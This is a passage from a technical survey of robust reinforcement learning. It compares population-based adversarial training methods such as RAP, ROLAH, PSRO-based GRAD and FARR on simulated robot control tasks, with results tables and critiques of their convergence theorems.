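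On Half-Cheetah, the improvement is smaller but more even. Agents trained against five adversaries beat those trained against one on all eight tests, by 390 to 970 points. Their returns also varied more. The average standard deviation per test was about 450 with one adversary, 1,260 with three and 1,070 with five. One standard deviation below the mean, the returns are roughly 5,200 with one adversary, 4,800 with three and 5,300 with five. Someone who trains a single agent and has an unlucky run would therefore gain almost nothing from five adversaries, and could do worse with three than with one.

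On Ant, training against a population helped by at most about 4% on the four easier tests. On the four harder ones, agents trained against a single adversary did slightly better than those trained against three or five. These differences are small compared with the spread, so the safest reading is that extra adversaries made no difference to Ant's worst cases.

### Reruns and later uses

The closest replication of the original experiment is in the appendix of *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022), which trained Half-Cheetah agents against three adversaries, picking one at random for each training episode. The study trained 50 agents of each type for 2.5 million steps, kept the 25 with the best final scores, and tested them on an 8 × 8 grid of friction and mass values. The adversarially trained agents were more robust than agents trained alone. But the experiment had no single-adversary group,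 so it confirms that adversarial training helped but doesn't test whether three adversaries are better than one.

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues got a much less favourable result in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022). They compared RAP, RARL and two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), on a cart that balances a pole. After training, they applied random noise, sudden shifts, brief impulses and repeating waves to the cart's motor force, to its sensor readings, or as an external force on the pole.

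RAP did best under random noise in the motor force, but only by a small margin. Plain PPO did best when the motor force shifted suddenly and stayed shifted, and it balanced the pole almost perfectly for shifts of up to 5 newtons. RAP also failed at smaller motor impulses than the other three methods did. All three disturbances affect the agent's own actions, where RAP ought to have an advantage.

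Glossop and colleagues also varied the adversary's strength, which barely changed RAP's results in most tests. When they scaled up the physical parameters by half, RAP's error was between 16.9 and 17.6 at every strength, against 17.6 for PPO. RARL at a medium strength cut the error to 5.8, although its error with no disturbance rose from about 0.2 to 3.0. The two methods used different disturbances, since RARL's adversary tapped the pole and RAP's altered the motor force. The result therefore suggests that the type of disturbance can matter more than the number of adversaries, but it doesn't show that one adversary is better than several.

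Domain randomization did even better on this task. With the widest training ranges, it reduced the error under altered parameters from 17.3 to 0.18. It also reduced the error under random taps on the pole from 20.6 to 1.5, although it had trained on varied lengths and masses, not on taps. This advantage mostly disappeared on a harder task, in which a simulated quadrotor follows a circular path. On that task, RAP and RARL each beat PPO on the type of disturbance they had trained against.

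RAP has also been a baseline outside robot control. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used it in StarCraft II battles, where a team of units has to cooperate to defeat an enemy. The attacker overrides some units' actions for a limited number of steps. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over six battle scenarios and five training runs. Each column is a training method, and each row is an attack at test time.

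| | Ordinary training | Random attacks | RARL | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.7 | 99.3 | 92.5 | 94.7 |
| Random attacks | 78.6 | 89.4 | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Several learned attackers | 69.6 | 76.9 | 77.9 | 81.5 |
| Coordinated "wolfpack" attack | 39.4 | 63.5 | 52.5 | 58.5 |

RAP beat RARL in every row, but with five runs and standard deviations of 3 to 9 points, only the gap under random attacks is more than two standard errors, and only barely. Teams that trained on random attacks, without any learned adversary, did better than RAP in three of the four rows, including against the coordinated attack, which neither group had seen in training. RAP did better than these teams only when the test attackers were learned.

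Recent work on the original kind of task mostly omits RAP from its comparisons, as Lee and Lee did in 2026. *UACER* (2025), which uses an ensemble of critics (networks that estimate future return), compares its method with RARL, three later refinements of RARL, and plain SAC. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) did rerun RAP on Hopper, Walker2d and Half-Cheetah, using RARL-style forces instead of added torques.

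## Training on the most damaging adversaries

RAP trains the agent equally against every adversary, including those it has already learned to withstand. If three of ten adversaries can still topple the hopper, the agent learns little about those three from about 70% of the rollouts.

Training only against the worst adversary avoids this waste, but the worst adversary may be unrealistic. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* gives the example of a helicopter controller whose adversary can set physical parameters to values that no real helicopter could have. Training against that adversary makes the controller better in impossible conditions but worse in realistic ones. The paper, from a team at Duke University, proposes a compromise called ROLAH (Robust Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Herds), which trains the policy against the worst few adversaries.

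### Between the average and the worst case

Researchers had tried a similar compromise before anyone trained populations of adversaries. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trained agents on simulators with randomly varied physics. In each iteration, the researchers drew 240 combinations of torso mass, floor friction, joint damping and joint inertia, ran one rollout with each, and updated the agent on only the rollouts with the lowest returns. The table shows the trained hoppers' performance on a grid of physical parameters for each fraction of rollouts kept.

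| Fraction kept | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Keeping only the most damaging 10% of adversaries lowered the mean return by 5% but more than doubled the 10th-percentile return. Keeping only the worst 5% lowered the mean further and barely helped the worst cases. Keeping the worst half gave no benefit.

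Rajeswaran and colleagues also found that learning became unstable if, from the start, they kept only a small fraction of the rollouts. An agent that trains only on its failures has few successes to learn from, so they used every rollout for the first 100 of 200 iterations. *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (2017) applies the same compromise to supervised learning by minimising the average of the $k$ largest errors in a dataset.

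ROLAH selects adversaries instead of rollouts. Let $J_{(1)}\le J_{(2)}\le\dots\le J_{(m)}$ be the agent's expected returns against its $m$ adversaries, sorted from worst to best. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m}\;\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}J_{(i)}(\theta).$$

With $k=1$, only the worst adversary counts. With $k=m$, the sum covers all the adversaries and becomes RAP's uniform average.

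Suppose a fast agent earns 3,500 against nine adversaries and 200 against the tenth, while a cautious agent earns 2,300 against all ten. Their scores depend on $k$:

| | $k=10$ | $k=3$ | $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast agent | 3,170 | 2,400 | 200 |
| Cautious agent | 2,300 | 2,300 | 2,300 |

With $k=3$, training still favors the fast agent, although one adversary reliably topples it. This is the right choice only if the tenth adversary represents an impossible storm rather than a shove that could really happen. ROLAH ranks adversaries only by the agent's return, so it doesn't account for how plausible they are. It also gives the tenth adversary a third of the agent's training, compared with a tenth under uniform sampling. It is therefore less likely to overemphasize an implausible adversary than pure worst-case training is, but more likely to do so than RAP.

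With perfectly trained adversaries, the compromise would disappear, just as RAP's average would equal the worst case. ROLAH can therefore reduce pessimism only if some of the selected adversaries fall short of the worst disturbance, which conflicts with its other aim of finding that disturbance more reliably. In *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness*, the same group (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) later observed that weak adversaries and implausible ones don't offset each other.

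### How ROLAH works

The experiments used ten adversaries and trained on the worst three ($m=10$, $k=3$). Each of the 500 iterations has four steps:

1. Run the agent against all ten adversaries and estimate its return against each.
2. Update the three most damaging adversaries on the rollouts just collected, and leave the other seven unchanged.
3. Run the agent against all ten again, because the updates may have changed the ranking.
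4. Pick the three most damaging adversaries, collect new rollouts with them, and update the agent on those rollouts.

A rollout can have a low return because the adversary is strong or because the agent was unlucky. EPOpt trains on the same rollouts it selected for their low returns, so some of its training data reflects bad luck. ROLAH can also pick the wrong adversary because of a few unlucky rollouts, but in the last step it trains the agent on new rollouts.

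The ranking may be quite noisy. The listed batch size is 4,000, and if this counts simulated steps, as is usual, a batch holds only about four full-length Hopper rollouts. If the agent's returns against the third and fourth most damaging adversaries are 1,500 and 1,510, chance will largely decide which one the agent trains on. Ranking all ten adversaries twice per iteration also takes simulation that RAP doesn't need.

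Leaving seven adversaries unchanged could help or hurt. It might prevent cycling, because the unchanged adversaries preserve old attacks. In the wind game, suppose the agent has learned to withstand a north wind. The north-wind adversary drops out of the worst three and stops changing. If the agent later forgets how to handle a north wind, its return against that adversary falls, and the adversary rejoins the worst three and comes back into training.

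The selection could also shrink the effective population. All ten adversaries start as random networks, and the three that happen to do the most damage get the first updates. Training makes them more damaging, so they may keep being selected while the other seven are never trained. ROLAH would then have an effective population of three. The published results don't include how often the worst three changed, so it is unclear whether this happened.

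### What the two theorems prove

*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* offers two theorems as evidence that a modest number of adversaries can approximate the worst one. Both theorems are about a fixed set of adversaries that do not learn.

The first theorem measures how different two adversaries are by the largest gap in return that any agent could have between them:

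$$d(\phi,\phi')=\sup_{\theta}\,\big|J(\theta,\phi)-J(\theta,\phi')\big|.$$

We can now build a set of adversaries that are all more than $\epsilon$ apart, adding adversaries until no more fit. Every adversary is then within $\epsilon$ of one in the set, since otherwise we could add it. For any agent, the worst adversary in the set therefore gives a return within $\epsilon$ of the true worst case.

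This part of the theorem is correct, but there is a problem with the size of the set. The theorem gives a minimum of $r_{\max}/\epsilon$ adversaries, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest distance between any two. The Duke team take this to mean that about $1/\epsilon$ adversaries are enough, but a minimum doesn't show that any particular number is enough.

The number of adversaries needed can be very large. Even a constant push on Half-Cheetah takes six numbers to describe, two for each foot and two for the torso. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1, and the distance between two pushes is the largest difference in any of the six. With $\epsilon=0.1$, one adversary covers a range of 0.2 in each number. Covering every push then takes $5^6=15{,}625$ adversaries, while the theorem's formula gives 10. Covering adversaries that react to the robot's state would take many more.

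The theorem's minimum number of adversaries can also be too high. Suppose each adversary sets the return to a fixed number between 0 and 1, whatever the agent does. With $\epsilon=0.3$, the theorem requires at least four adversaries, but two are enough if one sets the return to 0.3 and the other to 0.7. These returns are more than 0.3 apart, and every number between 0 and 1 is within 0.3 of one of them.

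The second theorem draws the adversaries at random. Let $p$ be the chance that a single draw lands close enough to the worst adversary to be within $\epsilon$ of its effect. All $m$ draws miss with probability $(1-p)^m$, so keeping the chance of failure below $\delta$ requires

$$m\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-p)}.$$

The number of adversaries needed depends on $p$, the chance that a single draw lands near the worst adversary. If $p$ is 1%, the formula gives about 298 adversaries for 95% confidence, and ten draws would include one near the worst only 9.6% of the time. For ten draws to be enough at 95% confidence, $p$ would have to be 26%, and finding such adversaries is the problem that a population is meant to solve.

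The theorem also assumes that $p$ shrinks no faster than $\epsilon$, so that halving the permitted error at most halves the chance of success. That is reasonable if one number describes the adversary. If six numbers describe it and the draws are spread evenly, halving the distance divides the chance by $2^6=64$. The result also applies only to a fixed agent, whereas during training the worst adversary changes as the agent does.

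The Duke team acknowledges that neither approach is practical. Checking that two adversaries are far enough apart would mean searching over all possible agents, and nobody knows how to draw adversaries from near the worst one. ROLAH therefore trains its adversaries, and neither theorem covers trained adversaries. Training could turn a poor random adversary into a strong one, so ten adversaries might be enough in practice, but only experiments can show whether they are.

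### Results against newly trained attackers

The Duke team trained agents with no adversary, with RARL, with RAP and with ROLAH, all using TRPO. They then froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it, repeating this with ten random seeds. This is a much stronger test than the original RAP experiments, which used borrowed adversaries. The table gives normalised returns.

| | No adversary | RARL | RAP | ROLAH |
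|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, undisturbed | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Hopper, new attacker | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-Cheetah, undisturbed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Half-Cheetah, new attacker | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, undisturbed | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Walker2d, new attacker | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

ROLAH did best against new attackers on all three tasks. If the reported spreads are across ten separately trained agents, its lead over RAP is about three standard errors on Hopper and Walker2d, and about two on Half-Cheetah. But the spreads may instead be across ten attackers against a single agent, in which case we can't tell from them how much the results depend on a lucky training run.

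Much of ROLAH's lead over RAP is present without any attack. On Hopper, ROLAH is ahead by 0.11 undisturbed and by 0.14 under attack. On Walker2d, the RAP agent walks badly even undisturbed, and both methods keep about 80% of their undisturbed return under attack. The agents differ greatly in how well they resist attack only on Half-Cheetah, where ROLAH keeps 60% of its return and RAP keeps 32%. So on the other two tasks, ROLAH mainly produced a better controller, and most of its advantage remained under attack.

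When the Duke team varied the robots' mass and the floor's friction, ROLAH did clearly better on Hopper and Half-Cheetah and was competitive on Walker2d. With random noise added to the agent's actions, it did better on Hopper and Walker2d but tied with RARL on Half-Cheetah, at 0.76.

The rerun may have put RAP at a disadvantage. It used ten adversaries for both RAP and ROLAH and a batch size of 4,000, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues used three or five adversaries and batches of 100,000 steps. If the rerun's batch size is also measured in steps, a single batch might contain four or five long rollouts, leaving at least half of RAP's adversaries with no data. Running RAP with three adversaries would have been a fairer comparison.

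### The same comparison with PPO

The ranking changed when the Duke team repeated the experiment with PPO. On Hopper, agents trained with one adversary scored 0.88 against new attackers, about the same as ROLAH at 0.87. RAP scored 0.68, barely better than agents trained with no adversary (0.65).

For a single adversary on Hopper, switching from TRPO to PPO raised the score from 0.54 to 0.88. Replacing RARL with ROLAH under TRPO raised it slightly less, from 0.54 to 0.84. The single adversary's poor result under TRPO was therefore due at least as much to the optimiser as to having only one adversary.

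ROLAH also led on the other two tasks. On Half-Cheetah it scored 0.51, compared with 0.28 for RAP and 0.24 for RARL. On Walker2d it scored 0.71, compared with 0.53 for RAP and 0.51 for RARL. But the spreads were large, at 0.43 for ROLAH on Half-Cheetah and 0.37 on Walker2d. Even if the spreads describe ten independent agents, ROLAH's lead over RAP is only about 1.3 standard errors on each task.

All six comparisons favour ROLAH over RAP, and five favour it over a single adversary. The evidence that ROLAH improves on RAP is more consistent than the evidence that populations help in general, since RAP clearly beat RARL only on Hopper with TRPO.

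### Updating three adversaries or all ten

ROLAH differs from RAP in two ways, because it updates only the worst three adversaries and trains the agent on only the worst three. An ablation on Hopper helps separate these changes. In a variant called ROLAH-all, every adversary gets an update in each iteration, while the rest of the procedure stays the same. The scores under TRPO were:

| | Adversaries updated | Agent trains on | Return against new attackers |
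|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | All ten | All ten | 0.70 |
| ROLAH-all | All ten | Worst three | 0.63 |
| ROLAH | Worst three | Worst three | 0.84 |

Training the agent on the worst three adversaries didn't help while all ten kept learning. The drop from 0.70 to 0.63 is well within the noise. Performance improved only when the other seven stopped learning. This is surprising because the usual argument for ROLAH is about how the agent's training is divided among the adversaries, not about how many of them learn.

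In a further test, ROLAH-all agents also failed against the worst adversary in their own population, so overfitting to familiar opponents doesn't explain their failure. Ten adversaries that all keep improving may present the agent with too many changing attacks at once, or leaving some adversaries unchanged may help by preserving old attacks. The ablation can't distinguish these explanations, and it covers only one task.

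The Duke team didn't report results for other values of $k$. Comparing ROLAH with $k=1$ and $k=3$ would directly test whether averaging relieves pessimism. Without that test, there is no evidence that training on the worst three of ten adversaries works better than training on the single worst.

### When strong adversaries prevent learning

More recent work has found that worst-case training can do harm even when the disturbances are plausible. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary they could find. Their adversary makes small changes to what the agent observes instead of applying forces. They trained 17 agents per method and reported the median agent's results under six kinds of attack.

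| Return | Hopper | Walker2d | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 3,081 | 4,662 | 5,048 | 5,381 |
| Worst-case training, no attack | 2,101 | 2,095 | 1,412 | 1,709 |
| Ordinary training, worst attack | 79 | 336 | −213 | −3,107 |
| Worst-case training, worst attack | 1,001 | 1,270 | 1,079 | 1,648 |

Worst-case training made the agents much more robust but reduced their undisturbed return by between 32% and 72%. In the problem Li and colleagues study, the permitted changes to an observation can't change which action is best. In theory, the policy with the highest undisturbed return is then also the most robust, so an ideal training method wouldn't have to give up any return. One attack even raised the worst-case-trained hopper's return, from 2,101 to 3,156, which suggests that its policy was poor rather than cautious.

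Their explanation is that strong adversaries make it harder for gradient methods to find good policies. A gradient method improves a policy in small steps, and some of the intermediate policies may be fragile. Without an adversary, these policies still earn a reasonable return, so training can pass through them. A strong adversary sharply reduces their return. Training then stops at a policy that is robust but slow, because every small change makes it worse. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training got stuck this way from about a third of the starting policies.

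If this is right, a weaker adversary could produce a more robust agent. Li and colleagues tested this with an adversary that tries to change the agent's action probabilities as much as possible, whether or not the change lowers the return. Training against this adversary roughly doubled the return without disturbances compared with worst-case training, with gains from 75% on Hopper to 156% on Half-Cheetah. Return under the worst attack also rose, by 4% on Hopper, 61% on Ant, 173% on Walker2d and 209% on Half-Cheetah.

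The theory doesn't apply directly to physical forces, because a strong wind can change which action is best, so some loss of undisturbed return may be unavoidable. But the difficulty with small steps could arise in any max-min game. Even a realistic adversary may therefore be too strong to learn from, which is a different reason for softening the worst case from the one behind ROLAH.

Some evidence suggests this also happens with forces. Wu and colleagues plotted the states that a simulated walker visited during standard single-adversary training. In many of them, the walker's torso was low and it was barely moving forward. The adversary had kept the walker close to falling, where it could learn little about walking. On the same task, weakening the adversary in these risky states raised the final return and reduced the variation between runs, while strengthening it there made training much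 less stable.

Some ways of weakening the adversary don't work. One comparison method, which gradually raises the adversary's strength on a hand-made schedule, did worse than RARL against newly trained attackers on all four tasks. For example, it scored 193 to RARL's 268 on a cheetah running task and 301 to RARL's 498 on balancing a pole.

### Weighting instead of selecting

ROLAH gives each of the worst three adversaries a third of the agent's training and gives the fourth none. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a smoother rule. They train on a set of simulators with different physical parameters, and give simulator $i$ the weight

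$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\beta h_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta h_j}},$$

where $h_i$ is a score for how well the agent does in that simulator, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour the bad ones. (This is the form for simulators that start with equal weights.) At $\beta=0$ all the weights are equal. As $\beta$ grows, the weight shifts to the worst simulator.

For example, if the scores are 1, 2 and 3 and $\beta=1$, the weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Two simulators with nearly equal scores get nearly equal weights, so a small error in the scores can't remove either one from training.

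Kim and Sreenath set $\beta$ by limiting how far the weights can move from equal shares, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i w_i\log(w_i/\rho_i)$, where $\rho_i$ is the starting weight. Choosing three adversaries out of ten, as ROLAH does, gives a divergence of $\log(10/3)\approx1.20$, and choosing only the worst gives $\log 10\approx2.30$. Any limit below 2.30 would therefore prevent training from settling on just one of ten simulators.

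The scores also take less computation than ROLAH's. The method runs each simulator for a single step from a sample of states, rather than for full rollouts. It then uses the agent's critic to estimate how good the resulting states are, so the ranking is only as reliable as the critic.

On Walker2d, Kim and Sreenath scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values. Agents trained with equal weights did about as well as those trained with the adjusted weights when the change was 10% or less, but did worse when it was larger. Each setting used five seeds, and both groups kept the method's other component, which makes the value estimates more pessimistic.

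They also tested the full method on a quadrotor carrying a load on a flexible cable. With a heavier load, a longer cable and stronger disturbances than in training, its average tracking error was 9.4 cm, compared with 13.9 for EPOpt, 14.6 for domain randomization and 15.2 for RARL. The quadrotor never crashed with the full method in these tests, but it sometimes did with each of the others. In normal conditions the full method's error was 7.6 cm, close to plain PPO's 7.5 and lower than EPOpt's 9.1. Smooth weights may therefore avoid some of the caution that comes from training only on the worst cases, although the quadrotor test doesn't separate their effect from that of the pessimistic value estimates. The simulators in this method don't learn, and the comparisons included neither RAP nor ROLAH, so the experiments don't show whether smooth weights would also work better for adversaries that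 adapt to the agent.

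## Growing the population by adding best responses

RAP and ROLAH fix the number of adversaries in advance and rely on chance to make them different. Another family of methods starts with one agent and one adversary, and adds a new policy to either side only if that policy beats the other side's current mixture. Each new adversary therefore exploits a weakness that the earlier ones did not.

### The double oracle method

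The approach was originally a way to plan paths for robots playing laser tag. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), considered a robot that must cross a room where an opponent has hidden sensors. If the robot always takes the same path, the opponent will watch that path, so the robot needs a mixed strategy. A table of every path against every sensor placement would be enormous. But for any fixed mixture of placements, a standard route planner quickly finds the robot's best path. Game theorists call a procedure that returns a best response an oracle, and this method uses one for each side:

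1. Fill in a table with the payoff for every pairing of policies in the two populations.
2. Solve the table as a small game. This gives each side a mixture that would be an equilibrium if no other policies existed.
3. Find each side's best response to the other side's mixture, searching all possible policies.
4. Add the best responses to the populations and repeat, until neither one improves on the current mixtures.

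Each round also limits how far the current mixtures can be from the solution. Let $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_v$ be the agent's and adversary's mixtures, and let $V$ be the agent's average return at the equilibrium of the full game. Then

$$\min_{\phi} J(\sigma_a,\phi)\;\le\;V\;\le\;\max_{\theta} J(\theta,\sigma_v).$$

The left side is the return the agent's mixture guarantees against any adversary, and the right side is the highest return any agent could get against the adversary's mixture. When the two are equal, the mixtures form an equilibrium.

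With a finite number of policies, the process must eventually end, because every round that doesn't end it adds at least one new policy. In the worst case, the method adds every policy in the game, as it must in rock-paper-scissors. It stopped much sooner in the laser-tag problem. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues solved the problem in 30 rounds and 18 seconds. Solving the whole problem at once took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran short of memory.

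### The wind game, round by round

The wind game from earlier shows how the method finds a cautious policy. The agent's return is 10 for leaning into the wind, 0 for leaning the wrong way and 7 for bracing. Suppose the method starts with an agent that leans north and an adversary that sends a north wind.

| Round | Agent's mixture | Adversary's mixture | Agent's guarantee | Best possible return against this adversary | Policy added |
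|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lean north | North wind | 0 | 10 | South wind |
| 2 | Lean north | South wind | 0 | 10 | Lean south |
| 3 | Lean north or south, 50% each | North or south wind, 50% each | 5 | 7 | Brace |
| 4 | Brace | North or south wind, 50% each | 7 | 7 | None |

In round 3, the adversary's mixture is balanced for the first time. Leaning either way now earns 5 on average, so bracing is the best response. In round 4, no new agent can earn more than 7 and no new adversary can hold the agent below 7, so the process stops. The agent's final mixture puts all its weight on bracing, so an engineer could deploy that policy and discard the other two.

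Solving the table avoids the cycling that can occur when each side trains only against the other's latest policy. Unlike uniform sampling, it also corrects for duplicates. The solution can give the south wind half the weight no matter how many copies of the north wind the population contains.

### Learned best responses

A route planner can't find the best controller for a walking robot, so Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO) replaces the exact oracle with reinforcement learning and estimates each payoff in the table by simulation. Lanctot and colleagues introduced PSRO in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, where they also swapped partners between training runs. While a new policy trains, its opponents' policies are fixed, and only which opponent is drawn from the mixture varies. Finding each best response is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning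 problem, whereas in RAP all the networks change at once.

PSRO also includes some simpler schemes as special cases. It becomes repeated best response if all the weight goes on the opponent's latest policy, and the classical method of fictitious play if every past policy gets equal weight. These are close to the two schemes that Quick and colleagues compared on wind turbines, where keeping old adversaries didn't produce the best controller. They didn't test weights from solving a payoff table, so their results provide little evidence about PSRO itself.

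An agent trained only against an equilibrium mixture may get no practice in the situations that a mild disturbance would produce, for example, because an equilibrium adversary may never use one. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the population a minimum probability. This makes the agent more general, but the mixture is no longer exactly the equilibrium of the table.

### Disturbances that change gradually

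Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, applied PSRO to robust control with a method called GRAD (Game-theoretic Response approach for Adversarial Defense). They also proposed a more realistic kind of disturbance. Most adversaries can push as hard as the limit allows in one direction and then reverse completely at the next step, which real wind doesn't do. A temporally coupled adversary has to satisfy two limits:

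$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon .$$

Here $p_t$ is the disturbance the adversary adds to the agent's action or observation at step $t$. The first limit is the usual cap on the disturbance's size, and the second caps its change from one step to the next. If $\bar\epsilon$ is at least $2\epsilon$, the second limit has no effect.

Liang and colleagues usually set $\bar\epsilon=\epsilon/5$, so a full reversal takes at least ten steps, or 0.08 seconds in Hopper. This limit rules out jitter but still lets the disturbance change much faster than most real winds do.

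Every coupled attack is also a legal standard attack, so a perfectly trained standard attacker would do at least as much damage as a coupled one. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, however, coupled attackers sometimes did more. Against agents trained with WocaR-PPO, a method that estimates an agent's worst-case return without training an adversary, the coupled attackers did the most damage at a tight limit of $\bar\epsilon = 0.02$ and less as the limit loosened. Liang and colleagues explain that a tighter limit leaves fewer attacks to search, so a good one is easier to find. This supports the explanation that training often produces weak adversaries. It also means that an agent's good score against a standard attacker may partly reflect poor attacker training.

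GRAD follows the PSRO steps with PPO as the learner. In each round, a new agent and a new adversary each train against opponents drawn from the other side's current mixture. Both then join their populations, and simulation fills in the missing table entries. Both disturbance limits rise from zero to their full values over the first half of training, so the agent doesn't face the strongest attacks before it can walk. The networks include a small recurrent layer as memory, which could let an agent work out the current disturbance from the last few steps. The output is a mixture of agents, so using it as designed means storing several networks and drawing one for each rollout.

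### What the convergence proof covers

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if rollouts have a fixed maximum length, there are finitely many actions, and every trained best response comes within $\delta/4$ of the true best response. The method stops when the two new policies together gain less than $\delta/2$ over the current mixtures. The true best responses could then gain at most another $\delta/4$ each, so the total possible gain is less than $\delta$. Until the method stops, every round adds at least one new deterministic policy to the populations. Only finitely many such policies exist, so the method must stop.

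But this finite number can be too large for the proof to be useful in practice. Suppose each of Hopper's three torques could take only three values, giving 27 possible actions. A policy could then choose actions for just 100 states in $27^{100}$ ways, or about $10^{143}$. The proof that the method eventually stops therefore doesn't guarantee that it comes close to an equilibrium after a few rounds.

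The experiments also use continuous actions, which the proof doesn't cover. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* proves convergence for a class of continuous two-player zero-sum games in which each player's strategy set is compact (roughly, closed and bounded). This suggests that continuous actions needn't be a fundamental obstacle, although the method still depends on finding best responses.

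The assumption about best responses is the hardest to justify. Suppose that in round 1 of the wind game, the new adversary's training gets stuck and misses the south wind. Neither side then adds anything, and the method stops with an agent that always leans north. Its measured exploitability is 0, but its true exploitability is 10. A gradient method could easily make this mistake. *DiffFP* (2025) makes the related point that limited computing budgets cut each round's training short and fill the population with undertrained policies.

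### How GRAD performed

Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on Hopper, Walker2d, Half-Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid. For each method, they trained ten agents from different seeds, then trained attackers from scratch against the finished agents. They reported results for the agent with the median robust performance, which is fairer than picking the best one. However, the published spreads cover 100 episodes with that one agent, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

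Under coupled attacks on the agent's observations, GRAD's return was on average 45% higher than the strongest baseline's. Under attacks on the agent's actions, GRAD led on Humanoid by 17% for standard attacks and 40% for coupled ones. Under coupled attacks on both observations and actions, it led by at least 10% on every task.

GRAD's advantage could come from having trained against coupled attacks, which most of the baselines had not. For observation attacks, Liang and colleagues tested this with a baseline called PA-ATLA-PPO*, which alternates between training an agent and training a single coupled adversary. This baseline did not match GRAD, which suggests that familiarity with coupled attacks doesn't explain the whole advantage. The experiment on combined attacks had a similar control.

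These controls don't isolate the effect of the population. GRAD also froze opponents during training, chose their weights by solving a table, and trained for more steps than the alternating baselines. Any of these could account for part of the gain. In the action-attack experiment, none of the baselines had trained on coupled attacks. Two were methods from Tessler and colleagues, and the third was WocaR-PPO, which was designed for observation attacks. The 17% and 40% leads are therefore weaker evidence for PSRO than the 45% lead, even though action attacks are closer to physical disturbances.

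Liang and colleagues also tried a coupled attacker whose limit applies to the average of its last ten disturbances. The returns were:

| | Hopper | Walker2d | Half-Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

GRAD beat the better baseline on every task, by 5% on Half-Cheetah, 36% on Humanoid and 19% on average. Its advantage depends a good deal on the task and the exact form of the attack.

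A smaller experiment changed the robots' bodies, which is closer to the original purpose of RARL. With a stiffer leg joint, GRAD's hopper scored 2,692, compared with 2,359 for the better of two versions of RNAC, a method designed for inaccurate simulators. With a stiffer foot joint on Walker2d, the scores were 4,204 and 4,129. Restricting a motor in Half-Cheetah's back reduced GRAD's score from 6,047 to 1,369. That was still better than RNAC's 1,143, but neither agent performed well.

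None of these comparisons included RAP as a baseline. Liang and colleagues cite it, but they group it with methods that use gradient-based attacks on observations, even though RAP's adversaries are learned policies that alter actions. It is therefore unclear whether training against a grown population produces a more robust policy than training against a fixed-size population sampled uniformly.

### When the worst adversary makes the task impossible

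Finding stronger adversaries can make an agent worse if some of them are unbeatable, because a better search will find those sooner. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a recurring problem, along with the opposite problem that weak attacks produce little robustness.

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, proposed a way to exclude impossible conditions without listing them. The designer chooses a return $\lambda$ that a competent agent ought to reach. A disturbance is feasible if some agent could reach $\lambda$ under it. The method, FARR, replaces the agent's return with

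$$J^{\lambda}(\theta,\phi)=\begin{cases}C & \text{if } \max_{\theta'}J(\theta',\phi)<\lambda,\\ J(\theta,\phi) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $C$ is larger than any return the agent could really earn. Because the adversary wants this number to be low, it always does better by choosing a feasible disturbance. Lanier and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the new game is also an equilibrium of the original game with the infeasible disturbances removed.

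A small grid world, in which a platform is surrounded by lava, illustrates the problem. The agent has to find a hidden goal and loses a point for every step, up to 20. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends, even if the goal is there. An ordinary adversary always hides the goal in the lava, so the agent learns to jump in immediately, because it would lose 20 points searching the platform. The agent learns the same behaviour under domain randomization, since most of the possible goals are in lava. With $\lambda=-10$, FARR excludes those goals, and the agent learns to search the platform.

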